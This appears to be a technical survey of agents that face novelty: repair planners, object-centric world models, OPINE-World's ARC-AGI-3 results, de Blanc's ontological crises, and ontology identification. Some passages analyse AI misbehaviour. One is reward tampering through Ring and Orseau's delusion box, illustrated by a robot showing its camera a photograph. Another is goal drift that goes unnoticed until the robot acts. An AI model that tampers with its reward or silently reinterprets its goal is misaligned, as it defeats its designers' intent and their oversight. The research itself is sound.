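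Adding reinforcement learning raised the share of games completed to 66.6 per cent. When birch trees gave no rubber, the learning agent broke every birch, which left its planner with only oaks to choose from. That works in Polycraft but would be harmful in a robot meant to keep plants alive. Adding a model of other actors' behaviour as well improved detection to 88.7 per cent but cut the games completed to 61.9 per cent. Goel and colleagues suspect that the learner's experiments changed how other actors behaved, and that the agent then mistook these changes for novelties and wasted time exploring them.

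### Repairs in a military simulator

Chao and colleagues applied HYDRA to simulated missions in which aircraft try to destroy a ground target without being hit by missiles. In campaigns of 20 battles, they compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair. In the more detailed of two simulators, the planner without repair destroyed no targets once a novelty had appeared. The table shows how often HYDRA destroyed the target.

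| Novelty | Targets destroyed, detailed simulator | Targets destroyed, simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A protected site is near the target | 5% | 5% |
| Enemy missiles have a longer range | 9% | 100% |
| The target is harder to destroy | 64% | 100% |
| Severe weather | 71% | 85% |

The low figure for protected sites is deliberate, because the designers made the agent abort the mission if the attack would endanger one. The drop from 100 to 9 per cent for missile range is a real weakness. The detailed simulator has much more randomness, and the agent's model did not yet capture all of it. An aircraft might enter the missiles' range and escape by luck, or one aircraft might be lost and the other survive, and no available edit to the model could explain either outcome. False alarms also reduced performance. In the missile-range campaign the false-alarm rate was 22 per cent, and HYDRA destroyed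 only 78 per cent of targets before the novelty appeared, while the planner without repair destroyed them all.

In the simpler simulator, the agent sometimes succeeded with the wrong explanation. When advanced enemy jets shot down an aircraft, the agent concluded that the ground missiles had a longer range. It then chose a route farther from the missiles, which happened to avoid the jets too.

The same thing could happen on the island. Suppose the ferns do depend on the grey growth, and some die after the robot sprays them. The simplest repair is to add "the fern dies" to the effects of spraying. The robot would correctly stop spraying, but its model would now imply that the spray is poisonous to ferns. It might then scrape the growth off other ferns by hand, and those would die too.

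### Asking a language model what is missing

HYDRA can only make edits that its designers have listed. A language model can suggest others, because its training text covers many objects and actions that designers would not think to include. COWP, which Yan Ding and colleagues published in 2023, was an early planner that used a language model to supply knowledge missing from its action descriptions. The team collected 561 situations in a dining domain, each of which could stop a robot from completing a task with a plan that normally works. COWP outperformed earlier methods on these situations.

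A language model's suggestions may be false. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, count COWP among the planners that treat such suggestions as facts. Their system, HUME, treats each suggestion as a hypothesis to check. The robot translates its instruction into a formal goal, such as "there is an object that is a burger, is vegetarian, is hot and is on a desk". It compares this goal with what it knows, and a language model proposes what might fill the gaps. HUME can guess where objects are and, unlike Tru-POMDP, can also guess their attributes and what actions do.

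Each hypothesis has a condition that must hold before the robot can check it. The robot must be at the fridge with the door open to check "there is a plate in the fridge", and it must be holding the plate to check "the plate is orange". The planner adds a checking action for each hypothesis and plans as if every check will succeed. Most actions carry a penalty of 1, but those that use an unchecked object carry a penalty of 10, so the planner tends to check early. If a check fails, the language model proposes a different hypothesis and the robot replans.

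A real robot was asked to fetch a zero-sugar drink and guessed that there was one in the fridge. It opened the fridge, picked up a can, looked at it from several sides and found that it was the ordinary version. It then guessed that there was a zero-sugar one on the kitchen island, and found it there. In another demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds. It guessed that the "increase" button added 10 seconds, saw that the button added 5, and corrected its model.

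Xiao and colleagues compared six planners. Three used a formal planning program and three used a language model to choose actions. Within each group, one kept its original model, one treated new suggestions as facts and one treated them as uncertain. They tested each on a version of the classic blocks puzzle with machines of unknown function, and on eight household tasks in five simulated houses, with three trials per house. Planners that kept their original model consistently failed. With both kinds of planner, treating suggestions as facts helped, and treating them as uncertain helped more. Tests on a real robot also favoured the uncertain version, though they covered only five tasks with three trials each. All the planners used GPT-4.1, a language model from April 2025, so the comparison may understate what newer models can do when they plan alone.

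Xiao and colleagues assume that the instruction names any concept the robot lacks. For example, "Serve a heated chicken burger" names burgers, chicken and heating. If the instruction were "Keep the plants alive", nothing in it would prompt HUME to propose that ferns depend on a grey growth. They hope that future versions will find missing concepts by analysing failures. HUME also treats statements only as true, false or unknown, without degrees of confidence, and its optimism is risky when a check can do permanent damage. They give the example of a robot that goes through an unknown door and can't reopen it from the other side.

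### Did the designers see it coming?

The test novelties came from templates, which limits what these results show. Both CartPole tests changed numbers that the agent's model already contained. Chao and colleagues chose by hand the five features that their agent could edit, and four of them (protected sites near targets, missile range, target strength and bad weather) match the four novelties in the detailed simulator. Such tests show that an agent can find the right setting among a few that its designers made adjustable, but not that it could cope with a change for which it has no setting.

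SAIL-ON's evaluators partly addressed this by concealing novelties and requiring each agent to work in several domains. Goel and colleagues explain that concealment matters because an agent can become very good at its designers' examples. For their own tests, they repeatedly designed novelties that their agent couldn't handle and then improved the agent until it could. But the evaluators concealed only the particular novelties. The teams knew the eight types, and the programme expected agents to characterise novelties in those terms.

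The published scores also make it hard to compare performance on known and concealed novelties, which is the most important comparison. Goel and colleagues' overall figures average all 288 novelties, three-quarters of which the designers had known about, so an agent could do well on those and badly on the rest without the average showing it. They do report that the learning agent beat the basic one on some of the concealed novelties. In a separate test on novelties from an outside team, their image-based detector caught 84.9 per cent of episodes containing a novelty, compared with 66.5 per cent for the novelties they knew, but its false alarms rose from 19.4 to 29.5 per cent of normal episodes. They suggest that the outside team's novelties were easier to see and that some of its normal scenes were unfamiliar to the detector.

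A different reply is that an agent doesn't need to understand a novelty to cope with it. The aircraft had no edit for enemy jets, but it avoided them by misjudging the missiles. This is some evidence that a few general edits can cover changes nobody planned for, although the success was partly luck.

Goel and colleagues argue that some anticipation is unavoidable, because an agent needs an initial ontology before it can notice anything out of place. They say their agent cannot handle new ontological categories. Holder and colleagues accept that true open-world tasks are very hard to test, because they are the ones nobody has considered yet, even in a simulator. In a physics game based on Angry Birds, where evaluators generated novelties automatically, people did better than the AI agents of the time.

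## Agents that learn objects and types from raw observation

The island robot gets only pixels from its camera, whereas the agents that play Polycraft get a list of the objects around them. Before the robot can count beetles or notice a new species, it has to divide each image into objects and work out which ones are the same type.

### A fixed number of slots

Many neural networks that find objects in images use slots, which are lists of numbers that each describe one part of the scene, ideally a single object. An encoder converts the image into a fixed number of slots. A decoder then converts each slot into a picture and a mask, which sets how much that picture contributes to each pixel of the final image. The contributions at each pixel add up to 1, so one slot can contribute more only if others contribute less. This encourages the slots to specialise in different objects. Training adjusts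 the network to make the combined pictures match the original image, so nobody has to label the objects.

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, an agent that uses slots. A second network predicts the next slots and the reward from past slots, actions and rewards, and the agent learns to act by practising on these predictions. The encoder produces the slots in a random order, so training has to pair each predicted slot with the most similar new one. This is a small data association problem, but STICA keeps only the closest matching, whereas the radar model can assign probabilities to other matchings.

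According to Nishimoto and Matsubara, most earlier agents that planned with object-based models could not handle objects that appear or disappear. This seriously limits a robot with a camera, since objects leave its view whenever it turns. Their agent, STICA, extracts slots from every frame and stores unchanging features, such as the agent's own body, in a separate background description. On eight first-person navigation tasks, its average score was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, a leading agent that represents the scene as a whole. STICA was best or joint best on seven tasks, but DreamerV3 was well ahead on the eighth, which had fewer objects. Tests on two of the tasks with parts of STICA removed showed that the slot-based world model alone gave only a marginal improvement. Most of the gain came from the networks that choose actions and learn which slots matter.

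STICA still has a fixed number of slots. If it has five slots and seven objects are in view, some objects must share a slot or become part of the background. It also has no separate variable for an object's type, so it cannot represent that two beetles belong to the same species.

### Four models that grow

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele et al., 2025) describes an agent of the same name that adds objects and types as needed. The agent uses no neural networks. Its world model consists of four mixture models, each of which can gain components up to a limit.

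| Model | What one component represents | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | An object, as a patch of colour | 32 |
| Identity | A type, as a typical colour and size | 32 |
| Transition | A pattern of motion, such as falling | 500 |
| Recurrent | A situation, such as a ball near a paddle, and what follows it | 5,000 |

AXIOM's slot model assigns each of the 33,600 pixels in a 210 × 160 frame to an object by the pixel's colour and position. The identity model then gives each object a type, using three numbers for its colour and two for its width and height. The recurrent model uses the object's position, speed and type, the distance and type of its nearest neighbour, and the agent's action to predict a reward and select a pattern of motion. The transition model uses that pattern to calculate where the object will be next. Since the predictions depend on type, AXIOM can apply what it learns about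 one bomb to every bomb.

All four models grow by the same rule, a version of the Chinese restaurant rule without the random choice. For each new piece of data y, AXIOM finds the existing component c that predicts y best. It creates a new component if

log p(y | c) < log p₀(y) + log α

Here p₀(y) is the probability density of y under an empty component, and α sets how readily the model grows.

This rule can create a new kind sooner than the Chinese restaurant process does. In the earlier example of a 10 mm beetle, the density was 0.078 under group A, 0.123 under group B and 0.126 under a new kind. With α = 1, AXIOM's rule would create a new kind because 0.126 is the highest density. The Chinese restaurant process favoured group A because it already had four beetles, but AXIOM's rule ignores group sizes. With α = 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.0126 and the beetle would join an existing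 group.

AXIOM assigns each piece of data to a component once and never revisits it. Model updates therefore take about 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 221 for DreamerV3, but assigning data only once can leave the agent with many narrow components. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging pairs of components in its recurrent model. It tests each merger on data generated from its own model and accepts it if the combined component predicts rewards and motion at least as well as the separate ones. For example, suppose the agent has lost a point each time a ball hit the bottom of the screen, at several different places. After merging these events, it predicts that it will lose a point wherever the ball hits the bottom. AXIOM does not merge object types this way, so it can't use this procedure to undo a mistaken split between types.

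### Ten games in 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten simple arcade games whose objects are shapes of a single colour. They compared it with DreamerV3 and BBF, an agent that learns quickly without a world model. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each game. The table gives the total reward over those steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
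| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six games and tied for first in two. Its leads in Bounce and Impact were small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as the others in every game, but it came last in Cross and Drive by their own figures. The other agents were also still learning. Given 100,000 steps, BBF matched AXIOM's level in Hunt, though neither rival did in Gold.

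In Cross, the player has to get across a busy road. AXIOM chooses actions for information as well as reward, so it walks into cars at first, when collisions are informative. A version that chose actions only for reward got the best score of all, −7, because it stopped trying to cross after the first few collisions. Neither version would suit the island robot, which should not spray ferns out of curiosity or abandon them after one bad experience.

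Merging mattered most in games where the player moves freely in two dimensions. Without it, AXIOM's score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

### When the colours change

Halfway through some runs, the researchers changed the shape or colour of every object. AXIOM handled new shapes well because it still matched the objects to its existing types. New colours often made it create new types and relearn how they behaved, so its score fell and then recovered.

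In Explode, the player catches bombs that a bomber drops. After the colours changed, AXIOM created new types for the player and the bombs but gave the bomber the player's old type, because the bomber was now yellow, as the player had been. The researchers could correct this by making the identity model ignore colour, but that didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where rewards and hazards have the same shape. DreamerV3 also performed worse in some games after a colour change, while BBF seemed unaffected, perhaps because it had learned little by that point.

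The test shows how narrowly AXIOM defines a type. AXIOM would put two beetle species of the same colour and size into one type even if only one ate ferns. It would also split a species whose members change colour with age. Each new type is another normal distribution over the same five numbers, so the objection about base distributions applies too. The limit of 32 types is only two more than the 30 insect species in the robot's first sample.

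Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they built the basic assumptions into AXIOM by hand. These include the ideas that objects are patches of colour, that they move in simple patterns, and that each interacts mainly with its nearest neighbour. They leave to future work an agent that finds such assumptions for itself.

### World models as programs

A language model can write a world model as code, which allows much more varied rules. WorldCoder (Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, 2024) builds a program that predicts the result of each action, but it needs a description of the objects to start from.

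OPINE-World, from Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, can start from pixels. It keeps three kinds of record:

- Notes in ordinary language describe the objects, their types, possible rules and goals, and questions the agent has not settled.
- A Bayesian record counts what happened each time the agent took a given action with a given type of object in a given context.
- A Python program finds the objects in the image, predicts the next state and reward, and plans actions.

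After each action, the system compares the program's prediction with what happened. If they differ, the language model revises the program until it reproduces every step the agent has recorded. The agent then either follows a plan that the program predicts will earn a reward, or runs an experiment.

The agent can also correct its idea of the goal when a plan fails. In one game, it hypothesized that it would win by filling three cups. It dropped that hypothesis after filling all three and receiving no reward.

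The notes preserve explanations that the agent can't yet decide between. In another game, stepping on a plate opened a gate, and the agent at first concluded that the gate would stay open. When it later pressed the plate twice, it found that each press moved the gate between two positions. The notes recorded that the earlier observations had fitted both rules because the agent had never pressed the plate twice in those levels. In single runs of five games, Courtis and colleagues found that OPINE-World scored an average of 55.8 per cent with its notes and 17.2 per cent without them. With comments in its code but no separate notes, it scored 37.7 per cent.

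### Mixed outcomes and missing distinctions

The agent can use the Bayesian record to notice when its categories are too coarse. Suppose the agent told the player to move right ten times, and the player moved six times and stayed still the other four. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The ten situations must therefore have differed in some way that the record leaves out.

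The language model might propose a test for whether there is a wall to the player's right. If the player moved all six times there was no wall and stayed still all four times there was one, the test explains the difference.

The system measures the improvement with entropy, scaled to be 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. It estimates the probabilities with Laplace's rule. If there are two possible outcomes, the undivided group has probabilities of 7/12 and 5/12 and a scaled entropy of 0.98. The groups without and with a wall have scaled entropies of 0.54 and 0.65, and their average, weighted by the number of observations, is 0.59. Courtis and colleagues accept a distinction if it lowers the entropy by at least 0.05 and at least one of the new groups has three or more observations with nearly always the same outcome. The wall test lowers the entropy by 0.39 and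 also meets the second condition.

The record also guides exploration. For each group, the agent calculates

1 − s / (n + 1)

where n is the number of observations and s is how often the most common outcome occurred. The undivided group would score 1 − 6/11 = 0.45. After the split, the two groups score 0.14 and 0.20, so the agent has less reason to keep testing the wall and can investigate something else.

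Mixed outcomes can have causes other than a missing fact about the situation. The agent may have put a movable block and a fixed wall into one type, confused two objects between frames, or overlooked something in the game's history. The record does not show which cause is responsible, so the system has to test each explanation against the data. Unlike AXIOM, it can separate objects that look alike if they behave differently.

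This method would be less reliable on the island, where outcomes can depend on chance. Suppose the robot gives ten ferns the same treatment, and six recover by luck. A yes-or-no feature that each fern has with probability 1/2 would have a 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512, chance of perfectly separating the six that recovered from the four that didn't. If the robot checked 1,000 such features, all independent, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one would separate them perfectly and pass OPINE-World's test for a real distinction. Courtis and colleagues say that random or continuous environments would require major changes to the system.

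### Scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the objects are, what each action does and how to win. Later levels add new objects and rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

The score for a level is the squared ratio of the actions a person needed to the actions the agent used, capped slightly above 1. An agent that needs 40 actions where a person needed 20 gets (20/40)² = 0.25. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. An agent that matched human efficiency on the first two levels of a three-level game but failed the third would get (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 3), or 50 per cent.

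On the 25 public games, OPINE-World raised the score of the language model Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent, and that of GPT-5.5 from 0.5 to 84.3 per cent. It completed 20 games with Opus 4.8 and 21 with GPT-5.5. The best rival system that Courtis and colleagues compared scored 63.7 per cent with GPT-5.5, so not all of the improvement comes from OPINE-World's design. OPINE-World is also expensive. Its run with GPT-5.5 cost $17,334, while another system scored 50.2 per cent for a reported $446.

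Without the Bayesian record, the Opus 4.8 version scored 58.2 per cent and completed 12 games. Courtis and colleagues examined nine games in which this reduced version and the full one reached different levels. The full version discovered 920 distinct effects, compared with 449 for the reduced version. Both wrote code that accounted for nearly all the effects they had found, so the researchers conclude that the reduced version failed mainly because it gathered too little evidence. In one game, the reduced version kept rearranging pieces it already understood and never learned how the buttons worked.

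The full version may have found more effects partly because it completed more levels, and later levels contain more to discover. It completed 60 levels in these games and the reduced version 27, so they found about 15 and 17 effects per completed level, respectively. The reduced version also repeated earlier sequences of actions more than twice as often, which is stronger evidence that the record improved exploration. After 400 actions per game, a version that sometimes approached objects at random scored 39.5 per cent, compared with 53.0 for the reduced version and 66.0 for the full one.

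### New to the game or new to the agent

These scores are evidence that an agent can form useful categories without a list of objects, types or adjustable settings from its designers. Most of the novelty tests for planning agents supplied at least one of these. OPINE-World can create a new distinction by writing any short function of the objects on the screen, so its designers don't have to anticipate which distinctions it will need.

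The games are still much easier to learn from than an island, because an action in a given state always has the same effect and a player can usually restart the level after a mistake. OPINE-World tends to try whatever its model explains least well, which is sensible in a game but could kill ferns on an island. Its model can also reproduce its whole history correctly and still be wrong about an object it has never touched.

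The kinds it discovered may also be less new than they seem. Its notes describe parts of the games as a "conveyor", a "toggle" and a "projectile". The language model had presumably learned these concepts from its training text and only had to match them to the games. A current language model would also have learned that a lichen is a partnership, and could write a function that lists each specimen's partners. The botanists of the 1860s had no such text to learn from. Since people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game without instructions, even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can form a concept that people lack.

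## Goals defined over things the new model does not contain

An agent that can invent its own categories, as OPINE-World does, can also discard the ones its goal depends on. The island robot's goal is to have as many plants as possible alive at the end of the year, and "plant" is a category it may revise. De Blanc calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal is not well defined in the new one.

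In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and the model may not include them. The agent's predictions improve, but it can no longer score the outcomes it predicts, so it can't plan until it has translated its goal into the terms of the new model.

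### Terms that split, merge or refer to nothing

A term splits when one old category turns out to cover several things. Arbital's online article *Rescuing the utility function* describes people who value "warmth" and use the word for both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers. When they learn that these are physically different, they have to decide whether they still value both. The robot's "living lichen" also splits, into a living fungus and a living alga.

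Terms in a goal merge when several things in the old model turn out to be one. Suppose twenty of the robot's tagged ferns are shoots of a single plant, joined underground. If the robot used to count them as twenty plants and now counts them as one, it can let nineteen shoots die without lowering its score.

A term can also refer to nothing. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and anyone who valued warm things for their caloric would have been valuing something that doesn't exist. The LessWrong forum's entry *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer whose aims all depended on faith in God and who then loses that faith.

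### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) have the same actions and observations, because these depend on the agent's body.

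The old utility function can score only old states, so the method looks for a function φ that turns new states into old ones. This function is stochastic, which means that it can send one new state to several old states with different probabilities. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states r:

U₁(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) × U₀(r)

To choose φ, de Blanc requires each model to be able to simulate the other. This takes a second function, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. To simulate an action in the new model, the agent translates the new state into old states with φ, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about observations. The agent therefore looks for the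 φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a single starting state it is Σ p log(p/q), where p is a model's own probability for each result and q is the probability obtained by translation. It is zero when the two distributions match. The method adds up the divergences for all the states.

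### Four cells become five

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program started from random values and made small improvements until it could find no more. In ten runs it found several different solutions, and the best gave this φ:

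| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utility was 1 for old cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, so the new utility is 1 for new cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would want.

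The simulation is much less accurate in the middle of the corridor. A step right from new cell 2 leads to the middle cell. In the translated version, new cell 2 becomes old cell 2, and the step leads to old cell 3, which translates back to new cell 4 with probability 0.72 and to the middle cell with probability 0.28. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. That is true of the two ends, but the middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28.

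The agent's goal survives because it concerns one end of the row. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. Steps into and out of the middle cell would be worth half as much as the others, although the designer had valued all steps equally.

### What structure cannot settle

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies. A model that records only whether each of 300 plants is alive has 2³⁰⁰ states. The method also doesn't cover continuous models or an agent whose sensors have changed.

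In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper, one reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm when so many philosophical questions were open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if one swaps the two distributions. The total, however, stays the same if one swaps the old and new models.

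De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of the states, which creates a more basic limit. Suppose an agent in a corridor can only step forward or turn around, and can see only whether there is a wall in front of it. Its goal is to stand at the east end. The east and west halves of this model are mirror images, so any φ has a mirrored version with the same total. One version sends the agent to the east end and the other to the west end, and the random starting values decide which one the program finds.

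The agent could use its memory to break the tie. If it remembers starting at the west end, it can reject any translation that puts its starting point in the east. De Blanc's formula has no term for memories, but a designer could add one.

The lichen is a harder case because the robot's memory doesn't help it choose a translation. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on the subject for usually choosing examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want, and the corridor is one of these. Suppose the robot is responsible for 40 lichens, and in all its records a lichen's fungus and alga were either both alive or both dead. It could translate "living lichen" as "the fungus and the alga are both alive" or as "the alga is alive". Both translations give the same number of living lichens for every day on record.

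The robot then considers a fungicide that would save ten ferns from a disease. The fungicide would also kill the fungus in all 40 lichens but leave the algae alive. Under the first translation the robot would lose 30 plants overall, and under the second it would gain ten.

De Blanc's method would still match "alga alive, fungus dead" to whichever old state, "living lichen" or "dead lichen", behaves more like it. If the two fitted equally well, φ might give each a probability of one half, and every surviving alga would count as half a plant. The robot would then expect to lose ten plants overall and would not spray. But how closely an alga's behaviour resembles a lichen's does not show how much the designers would care about the alga.

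### How a bad translation would show

The harm that a bad translation does depends partly on whether anyone notices it.

| What happens to the goal | Example | Would people notice? |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes undefined | The robot finds nothing called a plant in its new model | Yes, if the robot reports an error |
| The robot can't affect it | The score depends on whether the ferns contain an odd or even number of atoms | Probably, because the robot has no reason to tend the plants |
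| It becomes something very different that the robot can pursue | The robot covers the island in algae | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| It stays nearly the same | The robot looks after the ferns as before, but counts a lichen by its alga | Perhaps not until it sprays |

The last row may be the most dangerous in a capable agent, because the agent seems to behave normally until its old and new goals conflict. LessWrong's entry warns that such changes could go undetected until something goes wrong. The first row is not necessarily safe either, because a robot with no usable goal might keep running the programs that charge its battery and maintain its tools, with nothing to direct them.

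### Scoring observations instead

One way to avoid the problem is to define utility over the agent's observations, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the agent changes its model. AIXI, for example, maximises a reward that is part of its observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to more general utility functions, which score whole histories of actions and observations. These functions must be continuous, because otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, delaying some action by one more step might always be better.

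De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about the changes an agent makes to its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it. If the island robot's reward depended on the number of plants in its camera images, it could hold a photograph of a forest in front of the lens.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes Ring and Orseau's general version of this worry, in which a "delusion box" lets an agent rewrite its own observations and so receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If the agent assigns probability P to such a box existing, trying to use it has an expected reward of at least P per step. If ignoring the box yields an average reward of r when the box exists, then ignoring it has an expected reward of at most rP + (1 − P). With r = 0.8, the agent prefers the box once P exceeds 5/6, and it can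 raise P by exploring.

Hibbard proposes instead that the agent first learn a model and then compute utility from the model's internal states, weighted by their probabilities. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. A robot built this way would gain nothing from the photograph, because its model would show that something was blocking the camera. Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples rather than a general proof.

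This brings back the problem that using percepts was supposed to avoid. The designers don't know in advance what the learned model will look like, so they have to describe what they value and hope that the description matches something in it. Hibbard accepts that it may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The agent also uses only the most probable model, so a new observation can make it switch to a model with different internal states, where it has to match the description again. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses this matching problem for an agent whose goal concerns the amount of diamond.

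Scoring percepts doesn't settle the lichen case either. Someone has to write a function that counts the plants in camera images, and it will return some number for a film of surviving algae even if nobody has thought about what that number should be.

### Never changing the ontology

Another reply is that a well-designed agent need never have an ontological crisis. Its designers write the prior and the utility function in the same language. The agent changes its confidence in hypotheses stated in that language, but it never changes the language. If the language is rich enough, some hypothesis will fit whatever the agent observes, and the utility function will apply to that hypothesis without having to be modified.

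AIXI comes closest to this ideal, with a prior that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes as favouring simpler environments. But if Demski and Garrabrant are right about small agents, a real robot could not avoid changing its ontology in this way.

Even with a rich enough prior, the goal can lose its intended meaning. A world of classical atoms can contain a computer that calculates the predictions of quantum physics. An agent that can believe only in classical atoms could explain quantum experiments by supposing that all its observations come from such a computer. Its temperature goal would still be well defined, but would refer to a region outside the computer that the agent might be unable to heat.

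A robot whose language allows only one organism per specimen can describe what happens to the lichen after the fungicide in at least two ways. The lichen could be a plant that can survive as a green film, or a plant that has died and left a green stain that spreads. Both hypotheses predict the same images, so no observation can decide between them, but only the first includes a living plant. The robot would rely on whichever hypothesis its prior favoured, perhaps because it took fewer bits to write. The choice between two translations has become a choice between two hypotheses, and the robot might make it without raising any error.

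### Finding what the old term was tracking

Arbital's article on rescuing the utility function takes a third approach. If a valued thing X turns out to consist of Y, then by default the agent should value Y as it valued X. People who care about warmth and learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles should go on preferring warm summers to cold ones, rather than conclude that nothing is warm.

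Arbital admits that consistency alone does not require an agent that cared about heat to carry that value over to moving particles. An agent that stops caring about heat is just as consistent, and neither agent wants to become the other. The argument is aimed at people who are undecided and would probably rather keep their values than lose them. It is much less useful for an agent without that preference.

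When a term in a goal refers to nothing, Arbital suggests returning to the earlier value behind it. Someone who valued caloric can return to the liking for warmth they had before they heard of caloric and apply it to the new physics, rather than look for the fluid most like caloric, which might be electricity. The robot can't do this by itself because it has only the rule about plants and no record of why its designers wrote it.

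Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which an old concept is certain to have a counterpart in a new model. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. The first agent's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows the variable, learning about one part gives no further information about the other.
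- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

If the second agent's variable also meets the mediation condition, it must determine the first agent's variable. This is because both parts carry the information in the first variable (redundancy), and the second variable must contain any information the parts share (mediation). Wentworth and Lorell prove that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be determined by every mediating variable the second agent might use.

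Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Any large chunk of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting a distant one. A quantum model that predicts the gas equally well and explains how the chunks are related must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if it has no atoms. De Blanc's agent could keep its goal by looking for that quantity.

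The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about whether heads or tails was more common in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common.

"Living lichen" also passes the test, at least in the robot's records. If the parts of a lichen have always lived or died together, looking at any one part shows whether the lichen is alive. The theorem then implies that the robot can work out "living lichen" from the states of the fungus and the alga. But the theorem covers only situations that have nonzero probability under the shared predictions. Neither the old model nor the robot's records include a lichen with a living alga and a dead fungus, so both translations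 satisfy the theorem. To choose between them, the robot would need to know why its designers wanted the plants alive, and they may never have decided whether their reasons apply to an alga on its own.

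## Finding the intended concept in a learned model

De Blanc's method translates a goal between two models already written out state by state. The island robot may instead learn its model from camera images, as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Its designers want it to keep plants alive, so they must work out which of those numbers, if any, represent living plants. Researchers use the term ontology identification for linking an intended goal to the right parts of a learned model whose form nobody knew in advance.

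In an ontological crisis, an agent that already has a workable goal changes its model. Ontology identification is necessary even if the model never changes, because the designers have no workable goal until they find the part of the model that represents the intended concept. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) uses both names for the broad problem of keeping a goal's effect the same when the model changes. The two problems overlap, since if the model keeps learning, the goal may need a new link to it after each change.

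### An agent that makes diamonds

Arbital explores the problem with an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power and a single goal, to make as much diamond as possible. This goal may be hard to specify, even though the amount of diamond is just the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The designers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents them.

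Suppose the agent, like AIXI, considers every program that could predict its observations. The designers can read a program's output, which is a prediction of what the webcam will show, but the program's internals can have any format. Even if the program simulates every atom in the world, the designers have no general rule for finding where it represents carbon.

The designers could fix the format by allowing only hypotheses about worlds made of classical atoms. Each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. This count is well defined in every world the agent can consider, but real atoms have nuclei and electrons. Like the agent with the temperature goal, this one would come to believe that a giant computer produces its observations, and would try to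 make diamond in the imagined world outside that computer.

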